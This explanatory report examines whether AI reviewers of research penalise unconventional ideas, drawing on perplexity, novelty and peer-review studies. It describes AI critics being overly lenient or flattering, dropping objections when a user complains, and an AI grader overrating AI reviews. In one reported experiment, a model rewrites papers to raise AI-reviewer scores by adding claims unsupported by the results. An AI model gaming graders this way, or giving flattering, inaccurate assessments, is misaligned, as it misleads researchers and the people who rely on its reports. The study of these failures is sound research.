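# Are AI critics biased against unconventional research ideas?

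## What AI critics do and what would count as a bias against unconventional ideas

An AI critic is a language model asked to judge a paper, proposal, argument or idea, either as a formal reviewer or in an ordinary chat. Language models learn from existing text, and most scientific text takes the accepted assumptions of its field for granted. An unconventional idea departs from those assumptions or from the field's usual methods. The question is whether AI critics fault such ideas for being unfamiliar, even when the reasoning behind them is good.

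A case from particle physics shows what is at stake. In February 2026, four physicists and an OpenAI executive released the paper "Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero". Gluons are the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and physicists use scattering amplitudes to calculate how likely an interaction is. Standard textbook arguments suggest that, at the simplest level of calculation, the amplitude is zero when one gluon has negative helicity (one of two possible spin orientations) and all the others have positive helicity. Those arguments assume that the gluons' momenta have no special alignment. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026), the arguments fail for one precisely defined alignment, where the amplitude is not zero. The physicists had worked out the cases with up to six gluons by hand, but their expressions were very complicated.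 GPT-5.2 Pro simplified them and produced a formula for any number of gluons. An internal OpenAI model then reached the same formula and generated a proof in about 12 hours.

So a model did useful work on a premise that contradicts the textbook. But this is weak evidence about AI criticism, because nobody reports having asked the model whether the premise was right. The four physicists had tried an earlier ChatGPT in the spring of 2025, and one of them, Andrew Strominger, says in Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) that it "just fumbled". He was describing a failure to simplify an expression, and he mentions no verdict against the idea. In *About the OpenAI Amplitudes Paper, but Not as Much as You’d Like* (2026), the physicist who writes the blog 4gravitons complained that neither the paper nor the press release includes the prompts or outputs, so outsiders cannot tell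 how much the humans supplied. OpenAI (2026) hosts a chat transcript for a follow-up paper on gravitons. It contains source text from the gluon paper, which suggests that the model received the surprising result as finished work.

It is unclear how surprising the result was. Vasily Sotnikov, a commenter on the blog, thought that people who work with such amplitudes should hardly have been surprised that the amplitudes can be nonzero. The blogger replied that probably few of them had thought it through.

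Suppose a student had given an AI critic only the claim and asked whether it was correct. The critic could have replied with the textbook argument, which is valid on its own assumptions, and the reply would have been wrong despite being fluent and orthodox. To avoid this mistake, the critic would have had to recognize that the argument depends on an assumption about alignment that does not hold in the student's case.

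### How a language model comes to judge research

A language model is first trained to predict text. A program feeds it a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. Perplexity measures how improbable a whole text is under the finished model. If the model gives every token in a passage a probability of one in twenty, the perplexity is 20. Perplexity tends to be low for text that resembles the training data and high for odd text. It does not directly measure truth, since a false claim written in stock phrases can be highly predictable.

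A model also has a knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. Nautilus, a science magazine, described an early ChatGPT as built on hundreds of gigabytes of text from webpages and other sources, gathered through September 2021. Later models have later cutoffs, and many can search the web. A search gives the model new pages to use during a task but doesn't change the habits it acquired in training.

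To turn a text predictor into an assistant, developers train it further on human preferences. In a common version, people pick the better of two answers to the same request, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developers adjust the language model towards answers with a high predicted rating. This moves the model towards the raters' notion of good criticism. The effect could be to make it more or less favourable to unconventional ideas, because raters may like encouragement but may also like firm correction of anything that resembles a crank theory.

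Models trained along these lines already review research on a large scale. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports on a pilot at AAAI-26, a major AI conference. All 22,977 main-track papers that reached full review received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human reviews. The system produced all the AI reviews in less than a day, for under a dollar per paper. It assessed each paper in five stages (story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance), then checked and revised its own draft. It gave no scores or accept/reject recommendations. Only 13.8% of the committee members who answered a survey agreed that the AI review had changed their view of the paper.

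Other conferences have tried narrower uses. In 2024, NeurIPS tested an assistant that helped authors with the submission checklist, and in 2025, ICLR gave reviewers AI feedback. Biswas and colleagues add that some reviewers use AI against their venue's explicit guidance. "AI scientist" systems also use AI critics, writing a paper, critiquing it and revising it in a loop. A mistaken objection may do more damage there than at a conference, since the system can drop an idea before any human sees it. Researchers also try out half-formed ideas in ordinary chat and may never show them to anyone else.

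### What a verdict can be about

"This idea is weak" can express several different judgments, and a critic can be right about one and wrong about another.

Research is sound if its reasoning, design and evidence support its conclusion. A claim's plausibility is how likely it looks given what the judge already believes or, for a language model, what its training has made probable. The gluon result was sound but looked implausible to a reader who remembered only the textbook. Low plausibility is a legitimate reason to check a proof twice, but it is not evidence of a specific error.

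Significance is how much a result would matter if it were correct. The AAAI-26 system assessed correctness and significance in separate stages. When Biswas and colleagues planted errors in published papers, the full system caught 76% of the errors in correctness and 45% of the errors about significance. In the survey, respondents rated the AI reviews above human ones for spotting technical errors, but in written comments they most often complained about how poorly the AI assessed novelty, significance and impact.

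Neither result shows the direction of the error, since a critic that judges novelty poorly may underrate unconventional papers, overrate them or rate them almost at random. The planted-error test counts only missed flaws, so a system that raised many groundless objections would not be penalized for them. One part of the design does favour the established literature, because the significance stage could search the web but was told to cite only work published at relevant venues.

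Novelty is how much a work differs from earlier work. Zhao and Zhang (2025) point out in *A Review on the Novelty Measurements of Academic Papers* that it always depends on the body of knowledge used for comparison. The same paper can therefore be new to one reader but not to another, which is how Sotnikov and the blogger disagreed over the gluon result. A language model without search can compare a paper only with work from before the model's knowledge cutoff, so it may mistake a recent finding for a strange one. Zhao and Zhang also distinguish novelty from breakthrough, a word they reserve for discoveries with a major impact.

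Disruption is a citation measure meant to capture one kind of impact, whether later papers cite a work instead of its predecessors. In the largest study of how novelty relates to disruption, novel papers tended to be less disruptive, contrary to what one might expect.

### Novelty and disruption across 41 million papers

Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Innovation by Displacement*, computed both quantities for about 41 million journal articles from 1965 onwards. Their measure of novelty, atypicality, looks at the journals in a paper's reference list. For each pair of journals they compare how often papers cite the two together with how often that would happen if the reference lists were shuffled:

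z = (observed − expected) / standard deviation

In a sociology paper, the z value is high for a citation pair of two leading sociology journals and low for a sociology journal paired with *Physical Review Letters*. The paper's score comes from the tenth percentile of its z values, which reflects its more unusual pairings, with the sign reversed so that a higher score means more novel.

Disruption depends on what happens afterwards. Let A be the number of later papers that cite the work but none of its references, B the number that cite both the work and its references, and C the number that cite only the references. Then

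D = (A − B) / (A + B + C)

and D runs from −1, where everyone who cites the work also cites what it built on, to +1, where the work has replaced its sources entirely.

Atypicality and disruption are negatively related in every scientific domain, period and team size that Li and colleagues examined. Their favourite example is Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, which laid a foundation for computer science. Its seven references are all to mainstream logic and mathematics, including work by Gödel, Church, Kleene and Hilbert. Its atypicality score of −13.75 marks it as conventional, but its disruption score is 0.71, in a collection where any score above 0.3 is in the top 1%. Turing drew a different conclusion from work that any young logician would have read. The negative relation holds only on average, and Watts and Strogatz's 1998 paper on small-world networks scores high on both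 measures.

Some caution about the strength of the result is warranted. To rule out differences between researchers, Li and colleagues compared 2,461 pairs of versions of the same work, such as a conference paper and the later journal article. Disruption fell by about 0.0009 for each one-point rise in atypicality. A 20-point rise would therefore go with a fall of about 0.018, which is tiny on a scale from −1 to +1, although a score of 0.02 is enough to put a paper in the top 5%. Revised versions also often have longer reference lists, and in one pair the list grew from 11 items to 47. More references give later authors more chances to cite one, and that alone can lower the disruption score. The negative relation also appeared when the team measured novelty by the distance between the fields a paper cites, but the greatest distance in a list also tends to grow with the list's length.

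An earlier paper involving two members of the same team found the opposite. In *New Directions in Science Emerge from Disconnection and Discord*, Lin, Evans and Wu (2021) reported that atypical papers were nearly twice as likely to disrupt as conventional ones. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the earlier analysis having conflated the tenth percentile of the z values, which captures novelty, with the median, which captures conventionality. If they are right, whether atypical papers appear more or less disruptive depends on which part of the reference list researchers measure.

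Tests of AI critics therefore need to treat "unconventional" as more than one quantity. Selecting unconventional papers by their unusual citations would classify Turing's work as conventional. A critic could favor unusual combinations and penalize direct challenges to a field's central idea, or the reverse, and a single test would detect only one of these tendencies. Disruption also can't be measured at the time of review. Lin and colleagues estimate that disruption scores take ten years or longer to settle, so a critic reviewing a new manuscript can respond to its unfamiliarity or its defiance of accepted views, but not to its eventual effect.

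### Conservatism bias, and why it is hard to measure

A critic has a conservatism bias if it gives an unconventional idea a lower rating than a conventional one of equal quality. A simple equation makes the definition exact:

score = a + b × quality + c × unconventional

Here a is how generous the critic is in general, b is how strongly the score follows quality, and c is how much the critic adds or subtracts for unconventionality alone. "Unconventional" is 1 for papers that break with their field and 0 for the rest. The critic is biased against unconventional ideas if c is below zero. For example, if a is 2, b is 1 and c is −1, a conventional paper of quality 6 scores 8 and an unconventional paper of the same quality scores 7, so the bias is one point.

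The papers being compared need to be of equal quality. Otherwise, unconventional papers could get lower scores on average simply because more of them are bad, even if c is zero. The difference in raw average scores is c plus b times the average difference in quality, so a fair critic looks biased whenever unconventional papers are worse on average.

The obvious remedy is to measure quality and hold it constant, but nobody observes quality directly. Researchers usually put human verdicts in its place, such as reviewers' scores or acceptance decisions, and human reviewers may have the same bias. Suppose the human score equals quality plus h for an unconventional paper, with h below zero. Substituting the human score for quality in the equation gives

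score = a + b × human score + (c − b × h) × unconventional

and the study estimates c − b × h where it wanted c. If b is 1 and humans and the model both take off one point, the estimate is −1 + 1 = 0, and the bias has vanished from view. If humans take off a point and the model takes off nothing, the estimate is +1, and a fair model looks too fond of unconventional work. A match between AI and human ratings therefore cannot clear an AI critic of this charge. It is compatible with both being fair and with both being prejudiced to the same degree.

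Better tests use cases where something other than a reviewer's opinion establishes the work's quality. This can be a proof (as with the gluon formula), an error the experimenter planted, or two copies of a text that differ in a single feature.

Other faults can mask a conservatism bias or be mistaken for one. Score inflation, meaning ratings systematically higher than those of human experts, belongs in a. A critic can rate every paper too highly and still deduct a point for breaking with convention, so a finding of inflation does not refute a finding of bias. Affiliation bias is a change in rating caused by the author's institution when the text is the same. If unconventional papers come more often from little-known institutions, a study that doesn't remove names will count that effect as part of c. In conversation, a critic may also capitulate, dropping a judgment because the user objects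 without offering new evidence or argument. The measured verdict then depends on whether the experimenter records the critic's first answer or a later one.

Many uses of an AI critic require a yes-or-no judgment. The critic can err by judging a sound idea to be flawed (a false rejection) or a flawed idea to be sound (a false acceptance). Stricter standards generally produce more false rejections and fewer false acceptances. A critic has a conservatism bias if it falsely rejects sound unconventional ideas more often than sound conventional ones. A high rate of false rejection alone doesn't establish this bias, because the critic may be equally harsh on everything. How much each error matters depends on how the critic is used, and partly on how many unconventional ideas are sound. False rejections may also be harder to discover, since a researcher who abandons an idea leaves nothing for others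 to check.

Human reviewers are an imperfect standard of comparison because they may be biased too. Zhao and Zhang list reviewers' conservative tendencies among the known limits of peer review, and the best-known experiment on this concerns grants. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan, Lakhani and Riedl (2016) randomly assigned evaluators to research proposals at a leading university. Across 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs, highly novel proposals received lower scores. Random assignment rules out the possibility that hostile evaluators sought out the novel proposals, but those proposals may still have been weaker, so the measurement problem remains in a milder form. In some historical cases, later science settled the quality of an idea. Gregor Mendel's work on heredity, from 1865, did not persuade his contemporaries and was recognized only 34 years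 after publication. Such cases don't show how often reviewers wrongly reject unconventional ideas, because nobody keeps a list of the ones they rightly rejected.

There are three views of AI critics. On the first, models trained on the established literature penalise ideas that depart from it, so c is below zero and good work suffers. On the second, AI critics' main error is praising weak work of every kind too readily. On the third, AI critics do reject most unconventional ideas, but this caution is justified because most such ideas are wrong.

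## The view that models trained on the literature penalise what departs from it

The worry that AI would penalise new ideas predates today's chatbots. Angela Cochran, a publishing executive at the American Society of Clinical Oncology, argued against AI in peer review at a public debate in 2018. She feared it would disadvantage authors writing on emerging topics, because an AI reviewer would be "only aware of what has been published in the past". In *AI in Peer Review* (Cochran and Christensen, 2026), she concedes that human reviewers penalise such authors too, though in 2018 she had thought AI was more likely to do so.

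One respondent quoted in IOP Publishing's *AI and peer review 2025 results* (2025) wrote that "AI can only draw from what is already in the LLM" (the large language model), whereas research should contribute something new. Jacobson (2025), in *AI peer review needs to be peer-reviewed*, suggested that training data might produce a "group think" assessment that favours work building on existing methods and misses the value of "out-of-the-box" ideas. He proposed a test in which human reviewers finish their own reports before seeing the AI's.

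The computer scientist Bryan Wilder made the fullest case for this view in May 2025, in *Equilibrium effects of LLM reviewing*. He argues that unusual ideas already struggle because peer review looks for consensus, but that an author can still be lucky enough to get sympathetic reviewers. If one model reviewed every paper, "there would be no lucky escape from the LLM reviewer". Wilder also admits that nobody seems to know what the models' preferences are.

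### How training data could shape a verdict

These remarks share the argument that a model's training data shapes its verdicts. The argument has several steps, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

A language model predicts best, on average, when its probabilities match the frequencies in its training text. If 98 of every 100 passages about some scattering amplitude give its value as zero, the best prediction gives "zero" a probability of about 0.98. The model writes a review by the same kind of prediction, so when a manuscript gives a nonzero value, the most probable next sentence of the review may be a correction to the textbook value of zero.

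Time lag makes this worse, because a model's training data still mentions an older technique more often after specialists have switched to a new one. In a *Nature* essay that Simon Tournier quotes on social media, Giorgio Gilestro points out that specialists know when a new technique should replace an older one, even if the new one has only just begun to appear in the training data.

There is little evidence that training on the literature makes models penalise ideas that depart from it. *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) lists tendencies of AI-generated text, including a preference for established theoretical frameworks over emerging ones. But the list is advice written in a model's own voice, and it concerns drafting rather than judging. An AI critic could describe a field in orthodox terms and still assess a challenge to it fairly. The literature also includes praise for bold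 discoveries, so a model could equally learn to praise claims that overturn accepted ones.

Models probably also learn from peer reviews, since some conferences publish theirs online. If reviewers dislike novelty, a model that imitates them will too. The grant experiment by Boudreau and colleagues suggests that this bias can be large. Riedl, who worked on it, told Times Higher Education that a proposal dropped about 30 places in a ranking of 150 when the evaluator specialised in its area, and that the penalty for high novelty was "comparable in size".

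AI critics do seem to favour some kinds of research, though not obviously the conventional kinds. *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* (2026) reviews several earlier findings. In tourism research, a small version of ChatGPT gave higher scores to papers with theories and advanced statistics and lower scores to papers with surveys. In clinical medicine, it scored theoretical biology relatively higher than studies with patients, perhaps because the biology papers claimed originality more explicitly. If so, it was favouring novelty, or at least claims of novelty. Another finding was that a prompt without neutral wording can introduce a bias between research paradigms, so some of the preference may come from the person who writes the prompt.

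Preference training could narrow the range of verdicts further. If seven out of ten raters prefer the answer that sides with the accepted view, the trained model may side with that view almost every time. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) cites six studies as showing that instruction-tuned models (models with further training to follow requests) produce homogeneous outputs. The studies support that claim, but they don't establish that the repeated answer is hostile to unconventional ideas.

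The last step in the argument concerns scale. Wilder gives the example of a borderline paper that needs two positive reviews out of three, where each human reviewer is equally likely to approve or reject it. With three human reviewers, the paper has a 50% chance of acceptance. If a language model replaces one of them and the author knows that it will approve, the paper needs approval from only one of the two humans, and its chance rises to 75%. If the model is certain to object, the paper needs approval from both humans, and its chance falls to 25%. Authors would soon learn to write the kind of paper the model approves.

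Repeated submission shows what Wilder means by a lucky escape. Suppose a paper has a 20% chance of acceptance by any human panel, and its author submits it to four conferences with independent panels. The chance that at least one accepts it is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. If a single model instead decides for all four conferences, always reaches the same verdict on the same paper, and accepts one such paper in five, the chance stays at 20% however often the author submits. This harm can occur without a conservatism bias, because the model is no harsher than the humans at any one conference. If the model does have such a bias, the author can't avoid it by submitting to another of these conferences.

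### Perplexity and the reception of two million papers

The argument assumes that unconventional science looks improbable to a language model. Zhang and Evans (2025), in *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact*, tested something close to this on a very large scale. They computed the perplexity of more than two million papers, using the abstract to stand for the whole paper:

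perplexity = exp( −(1/t) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) )

Here t is the number of tokens in the abstract, and p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) is the probability the model assigns to token i given the tokens before it. The calculation averages the logarithms of these probabilities, reverses the sign and exponentiates the result. In an abstract about glass-forming materials, Llama-3-8B gave the token "distort" a probability of about two in a million, because little in the preceding text suggested it. Many such tokens raise the abstract's perplexity.

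Zhang and Evans used five open models: OLMo-1B, OLMo-7B, Llama-3-8B, DeepSeek-LLM-7B and the much older GPT-2. They scored only papers from after each model's knowledge cutoff, since a model may give a paper high probability simply because the paper was in its training data. For the first three models, this left 1,859,096 journal papers. They used GPT-2 to score a separate set of 297,101 papers with known submission and acceptance dates. The models ranked the papers in nearly the same order, with correlations of at least 0.93.

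To check that perplexity captures what scientists find surprising, they asked 11 researchers to name surprising and unsurprising papers. They also collected papers from lists of the year's breakthroughs. The averages below come from OLMo-7B.

| Papers | Average perplexity |
|---|---|
| All journal papers in the natural and social sciences | 10.58 |
| Named as unsurprising by the researchers | 10.38 |
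| Named as surprising by the researchers | 16.22 |
| Linked to *Nature*'s ten people of 2024 | 14.70 |
| On *Physics World*'s list of 2024 breakthroughs | 13.74 |
| Later retracted | 12.70 |

Wording alone doesn't seem to explain the differences. When Zhang and Evans replaced up to ten words in an abstract with synonyms, the perplexity changed by less than half a standard deviation.

Human reviewers also disagreed more about high-perplexity papers. Among 8,005 conference papers with public review scores, the gap between a paper's highest and lowest score grew with perplexity, though the difference between the top and bottom fifths by perplexity was statistically significant for only two of the four models. Reviewers of high-perplexity papers reported less confidence and used words such as "perhaps" and "might" more often. Journals were more likely to accept these papers unusually fast or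 unusually slowly.

Average reviewer scores in this sample rose slightly with perplexity, which is some evidence against the idea that AI critics inherit a bias against novelty from human reviewers. The correlation was tiny, as low as 0.03 for one model, but papers with higher perplexity were clearly more likely to receive top scores. At seven major AI conferences, the 127 award-winning papers had higher perplexity than the other 10,639. A model that copied these reviewers would slightly favour surprising work. Boudreau and colleagues found the reverse for grant proposals, so a model's bias may depend on which reviews it learns from.

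Papers with higher perplexity are more likely to acknowledge money from DARPA, the US military's agency for speculative research, and less likely to acknowledge money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. When perplexity rises by a factor of about 2.7 (one unit on a natural-log scale), the odds at least double for DARPA and fall by at least 43% for the NIH. Zhang and Evans read this as a sign that DARPA has learned to back surprising ideas. But the two agencies fund different kinds of science, and biomedical abstracts may follow a more predictable format. The comparison also covers only published papers, so it can't show which proposals either agency turned down.

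In the natural and social sciences, high-perplexity papers were over-represented in both the most and the least prestigious 5% of journals. In the arts and humanities, the same rise in perplexity multiplied a paper's odds of appearing in a bottom journal by at least 3.5 and cut its odds of appearing in a top one by at least two-thirds. Citations to humanities papers also fell as perplexity rose. Zhang and Evans conclude that the sciences, unlike the humanities, reward surprise. Perplexity may also measure something different in the humanities, such as an unusual prose style or a subject that the training data barely cover.

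### Why a surprising text need not get a bad review

Zhang and Evans did not ask the models to rate papers. All the judgements in their study, from review scores to prizes, came from people. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, so a model could give an abstract a very low probability and still write a favourable review of it. The study does not test whether models would do this, which is the question that matters for AI critics. The models are also small, and the assistants people use as critics have had further training that may change how they respond to unusual claims.

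Averaging over a whole abstract also hides a single unorthodox claim, which is the kind of departure that matters most in a case like the gluon paper. Suppose a 200-token abstract has a perplexity of 10.58, and one word is changed so that the amplitude is "nonzero" instead of "zero". If the new word is a hundred times less probable and nothing else changes, the average log probability falls by log(100)/200, or about 0.023, and perplexity rises only to roughly 10.83, even though the abstract now contradicts the textbooks. An orthodox paper full of rare technical terms could easily score higher. Perplexity is therefore better at finding papers with unusual vocabulary and combinations of topics than at finding a conventional-looking paper with one sentence that contradicts accepted results.

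The retracted papers and the prize-winning work both had above-average perplexity, which makes it hard to treat surprise as a sign of either good or bad quality. A critic that marked papers down for being improbable would filter out some bad ones but also some of the best. Zhang and Evans instead recommend that funders use high perplexity to find ideas worth exploring. If that worked, the same property of language models that worries Cochran and Jacobson could help unconventional researchers get noticed.

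A direct test would have models judge papers of equal quality and check whether the verdicts worsen as the papers become less conventional. Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi (2025) did part of this in *Pre-review to Peer review*, where they had models review papers and compared the results with measures of novelty and disruption.

### Similar reviews and increasingly similar papers

Baumann and colleagues studied the 75,800 reviews of 19,490 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. A commercial detector had labelled 21% of the reviews as AI-generated. The team used a separate model to turn each review into a list of numbers, so that reviews with similar content and wording got similar lists. They then measured how closely the lists matched, with 1 meaning a perfect match.

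AI-written reviews of different papers resembled each other slightly more than all the other reviews did, with a similarity of 0.486 against 0.467. The difference was much larger in a controlled test on 60 of the papers, for which the team generated its own AI reviews. Human reviews of different papers had an average similarity of 0.470, compared with 0.553 for reviews by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.646 for reviews by OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Reviews of the same paper also matched more closely when AI wrote them (0.882 against 0.811). Some of this is stock phrasing, such as "how does the method handle", which Claude used in its reviews of 21.7% of the papers. But the gap widened when the team compared only the weaknesses and questions, so the similarity extends beyond polite summaries.

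Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that reviews can be worded alike without sharing opinions, so the scores are better evidence. Scores from different AI reviewers correlated at 0.49, while AI and human scores correlated at only 0.15. So the AI reviewers partly share a taste, and it isn't simply the taste of the humans who reviewed the same papers. This again weakens the imitation argument, though perhaps not by much, because human reviewers disagree so often that even a model that imitated them faithfully would match any one of them poorly.

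Baumann and colleagues argue that disagreement among human reviewers is useful because reviewers with different expertise make different mistakes, which partly cancel when a committee combines the reviews. Models trained on similar data are likely to make the same mistakes, which don't cancel. This matters for unconventional papers if Zhang and Evans are right that surprising work divides reviewers. A paper that divides reviewers needs one of them to champion it, and a panel of near-identical AI critics gives it fewer chances of finding one. But correlated judgements need not hurt unconventional papers, which would do well everywhere if the models' shared taste happened to favour them.

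The team also tested whether rewriting a paper could raise its score from AI reviewers. They gave a language model the full text and AI review of each of the 60 papers and told it to rewrite the paper for a higher score without doing new experiments. Then they submitted the new versions to the AI reviewers. Across 24 combinations of prompt, rewriting model and reviewing model, scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale. Each rewrite cost about 25 cents. The changes were mostly stylistic, with more hedging words such as "may" and more emphatic ones such as "robust". Most of the more substantive additions had no basis in the papers' results.

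The rewritten papers resembled each other more than the originals did. Average similarity between the opening parts of two papers rose from 0.497 to 0.529, or 6.5%. (The team reports 6,903 pairs, but 60 papers make only 1,770, so some papers presumably appear in more than one version.) Baumann and colleagues infer from this that AI reviewing could homogenise scientific writing and put unconventional but valuable research at a disadvantage. They did not measure that disadvantage. They didn't sort the 60 papers by how conventional their ideas were, so the experiment can't show whether unconventional papers began with lower scores or gained less from rewriting. If the AI reviewers mainly reward style, an author might even get a good score for a radical idea by writing it up in the expected manner.

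Cornel Nesseler, a professor at the University of Stavanger, reaches a similar conclusion from a single case in *AI-assisted reviews will result in ordinary, uncontroversial research* (2026). As a guest editor, he handled a paper whose statistics he thought were solid but whose theory he doubted, so he recruited two reviewers who knew the theory. Both recommended rejection, but their reports followed the same structure, focused on the statistics, and asked for more on ethics, which the paper already discussed. Nesseler suspected the reviewers had used AI but couldn't confirm it, and he stepped down when the chief editor told him to treat the reports as genuine. He predicts "uniform, uncontroversial and ordinary research" if such reports become normal. Even if his suspicion was right, neither reviewer objected to the paper for being unorthodox. They held it to a generic standard and largely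 missed the theory, which was the part that needed an expert.

Two simulations come closer to showing which research AI reviewers would put at a disadvantage. *Homogenization or Epistemic Pluralism*, presented at a sociology conference in August 2026, used real data from a large computer science conference and varied the share of AI reviewers on each panel. With more AI reviewers, panels became more positive overall, and applied topics gained ground at the expense of "foundational and critical areas". The abstract gives no effect sizes, and a foundational paper can be conventional, so this is evidence of a preference for certain topics more than of a conservatism bias. *LLM-REVal* (2025) simulated several rounds of research and review. Its AI reviewers overrated papers written by language models and undervalued critical work by humans, which the study attributes to preferences about language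 and to the way papers frame critical discussion. A paper that attacks its field's assumptions is likely to contain a lot of critical discussion, so this may be the most plausible way for an AI reviewer's preferences about writing to penalise unconventional ideas.

The premise that models absorb the biases of the literature can also lead to the opposite prediction. Journals favour positive results, so a model trained on them has few examples of failed research. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) argues that such a model may be poor at recognising flawed work and too quick to praise it. The paper proposes comparing AI reviews written with and without records of failed research in the prompt. If the records helped the critic find real errors and made it less generous, the lack of published failures would be causing false acceptances.

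## The view that AI critics are too generous, not too conservative

If AI critics praise too readily, conferences could publish weak papers, agencies could fund poor proposals, and AI scientist systems could spend their budgets on ideas that lead nowhere. A critic that also drops its objections whenever a user complains would make these mistakes more likely.

In *Automatically Evaluating the Paper Reviewing Capability of Large Language Models*, Shin, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave eight models 685 papers that human reviewers at ICLR had rejected between 2021 and 2024. They prompted the models to be critical and to end with "Accept" or "Reject". GPT-4o rejected 27.9% of the papers, Llama-405B 24.3% and DeepSeek-R1 23.8%. The other five models each rejected fewer than one in ten, and Llama-70B rejected about five papers.

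The content of the reviews may explain why. Shin and colleagues compared each model's list of strengths and weaknesses with the points in the meta-review, in which a senior reviewer summarises the human reviews and justifies the decision. Human experts raised about twice as many weaknesses as strengths, as one would expect for rejected papers. The models raised roughly equal numbers of each, whatever the paper. They also praised novelty often but rarely criticised a lack of it. The team measured agreement with the experts using an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a model raises the kinds of points the experts raised and few others. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.66 for novelty as a strength, 0.12 for novelty as a weakness, and 0.95 for weaknesses in validity (soundness and rigour).

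The prompt contained only the paper, so the models had to recall earlier work from their training, and it is hard to say that an idea has been done before without looking it up. The models date from 2024 and January 2025. The test also can't detect false rejections, because a model that rejected every paper would have had a perfect score.

### How widespread the generosity is

Leniency also appears outside computer science. Li, Zhao and Sun (2026, *New Biotechnology*) tested GPT-5, Qwen-Plus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 763 preprints, 398 of which had open peer reviews, and on 12 grant proposals. The models wrote substantive comments, especially on experimental design and statistics, but were more lenient overall than human reviewers and less likely to criticise a paper's positioning or ask for more citations. On a scale from 1 to 4, their ratings of the proposals clustered between 3.2 and 3.8,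 while the human average was 2.5. Twelve proposals is a small sample, but if nearly every proposal gets a rating near the top, a funder learns little about which ones to support.

AI critics may be generous mainly to weak work. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) compared GPT-5-mini with human reviewers on 1,441 conference papers and found that the model overrated the weaker papers but was closer to the humans on the stronger ones. The humans put more emphasis than the model on novelty and clarity, and less on empirical rigour and implementation.

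Tuning the reviewing prompt doesn't necessarily make AI reviewers less generous. The organisers of Agents4Science, a conference with AI authors and AI reviewers, tuned their prompt to maximise the correlation between AI scores and human scores on older ICLR papers. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro was still the most positive of the three AI reviewers and described one submission as "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless". Correlation is a poor check on generosity, because adding two points to every score leaves the correlation unchanged.

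A second model may not catch the leniency either. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) classed 514 concerns from human reviews as essential. The GPT model's reviews raised 46% of them, Qwen's 26% and Llama's 22%. Yet a language model that graded the reviews gave GPT's and Qwen's substantially higher overall scores than the human ones. Human reviewers also miss many of each other's concerns, so the low coverage is weaker evidence against the AI reviewers than it looks. The grading is more worrying for anyone who plans to have one AI supervise another.

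More recent results suggest that an AI critic's generosity depends on the model. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 on 300 submissions to ICLR 2026, split equally among papers chosen for talks, papers accepted as posters and rejected papers. All three models distinguished accepted papers from rejected ones. Gemini gave systematically higher ratings than the human reviewers, but GPT and Claude were fairly close to the humans on rejected papers and posters, and harsher on the papers chosen for talks.

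### Judging the novelty of research questions

A generous score for a whole paper could reflect many things, including good presentation, so *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) studies research questions instead. Because a question doesn't commit its author to a method or an answer, a judge can assess its novelty without deciding whether an experiment would work.

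They began with about 200,000 recent computer science preprints, took the most-cited tenth in each subfield, and kept those that had appeared in a journal or at a conference. For each remaining paper, language models identified the earlier works that had influenced it most, the gaps in those works that it addressed, and its main contributions. Gemini 3.1 Pro then reconstructed the question the paper had set out to answer. This produced 1,434 reference questions from 746 papers. Human judges checked 50 of them and agreed in every case that the paper addressed the question. Because a model also worded the reference questions, the comparison isn't simply between human and machine prose.

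Next, six models read the influential earlier works and each wrote five new questions. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored every question from 0 to 3 for originality, non-obviousness and how well it addressed a gap. They scored questions one at a time (standalone scoring) and also scored the reference question together with a model's five questions (comparative scoring). A model won on a measure if its highest-scoring question on that measure beat the reference question.

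In standalone scoring, GPT-5.5's best questions averaged 2.08 for non-obviousness, against 1.55 for the reference questions. Both judges preferred GPT-5.5's best question in 27.2% of cases, and 59.1% counted as ties. In comparative scoring, wins rose to 49.1% and ties fell to 36.8%. Losses hardly changed, from 13.7% to 14.1%, so seeing the questions together mostly turned ties into wins for the model. But for the weakest model, a small version of Qwen, losses rose more than wins.

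These win rates are hard to interpret because the models had five attempts and the reference had one. If all six questions were equally good and no scores tied, the highest-scoring of the model's five would beat the reference five times out of six, or 83% of the time. With Gemini as the judge, GPT-5.5 won 79.3% of the comparative contests on non-obviousness, which does not by itself prove that Gemini favoured it.

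The comparison with human experts is more informative. For 50 cases, two experts in the relevant fields compared GPT-5.5's best question with the reference question, without knowing which was which. They judged only non-obviousness.

| Evaluator | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the reference question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
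| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

The best-of-five rule probably exaggerates the gap between the experts and the judges, but it can't explain why both experts preferred the reference. They said many of the generated questions imitated the form of a research gap but were narrow and too close to the earlier papers. Self-preference doesn't explain the judges' verdicts, since both judges favoured the questions by GPT-5.5, which was not a judge. Gemini did so even though it had worded the reference questions.

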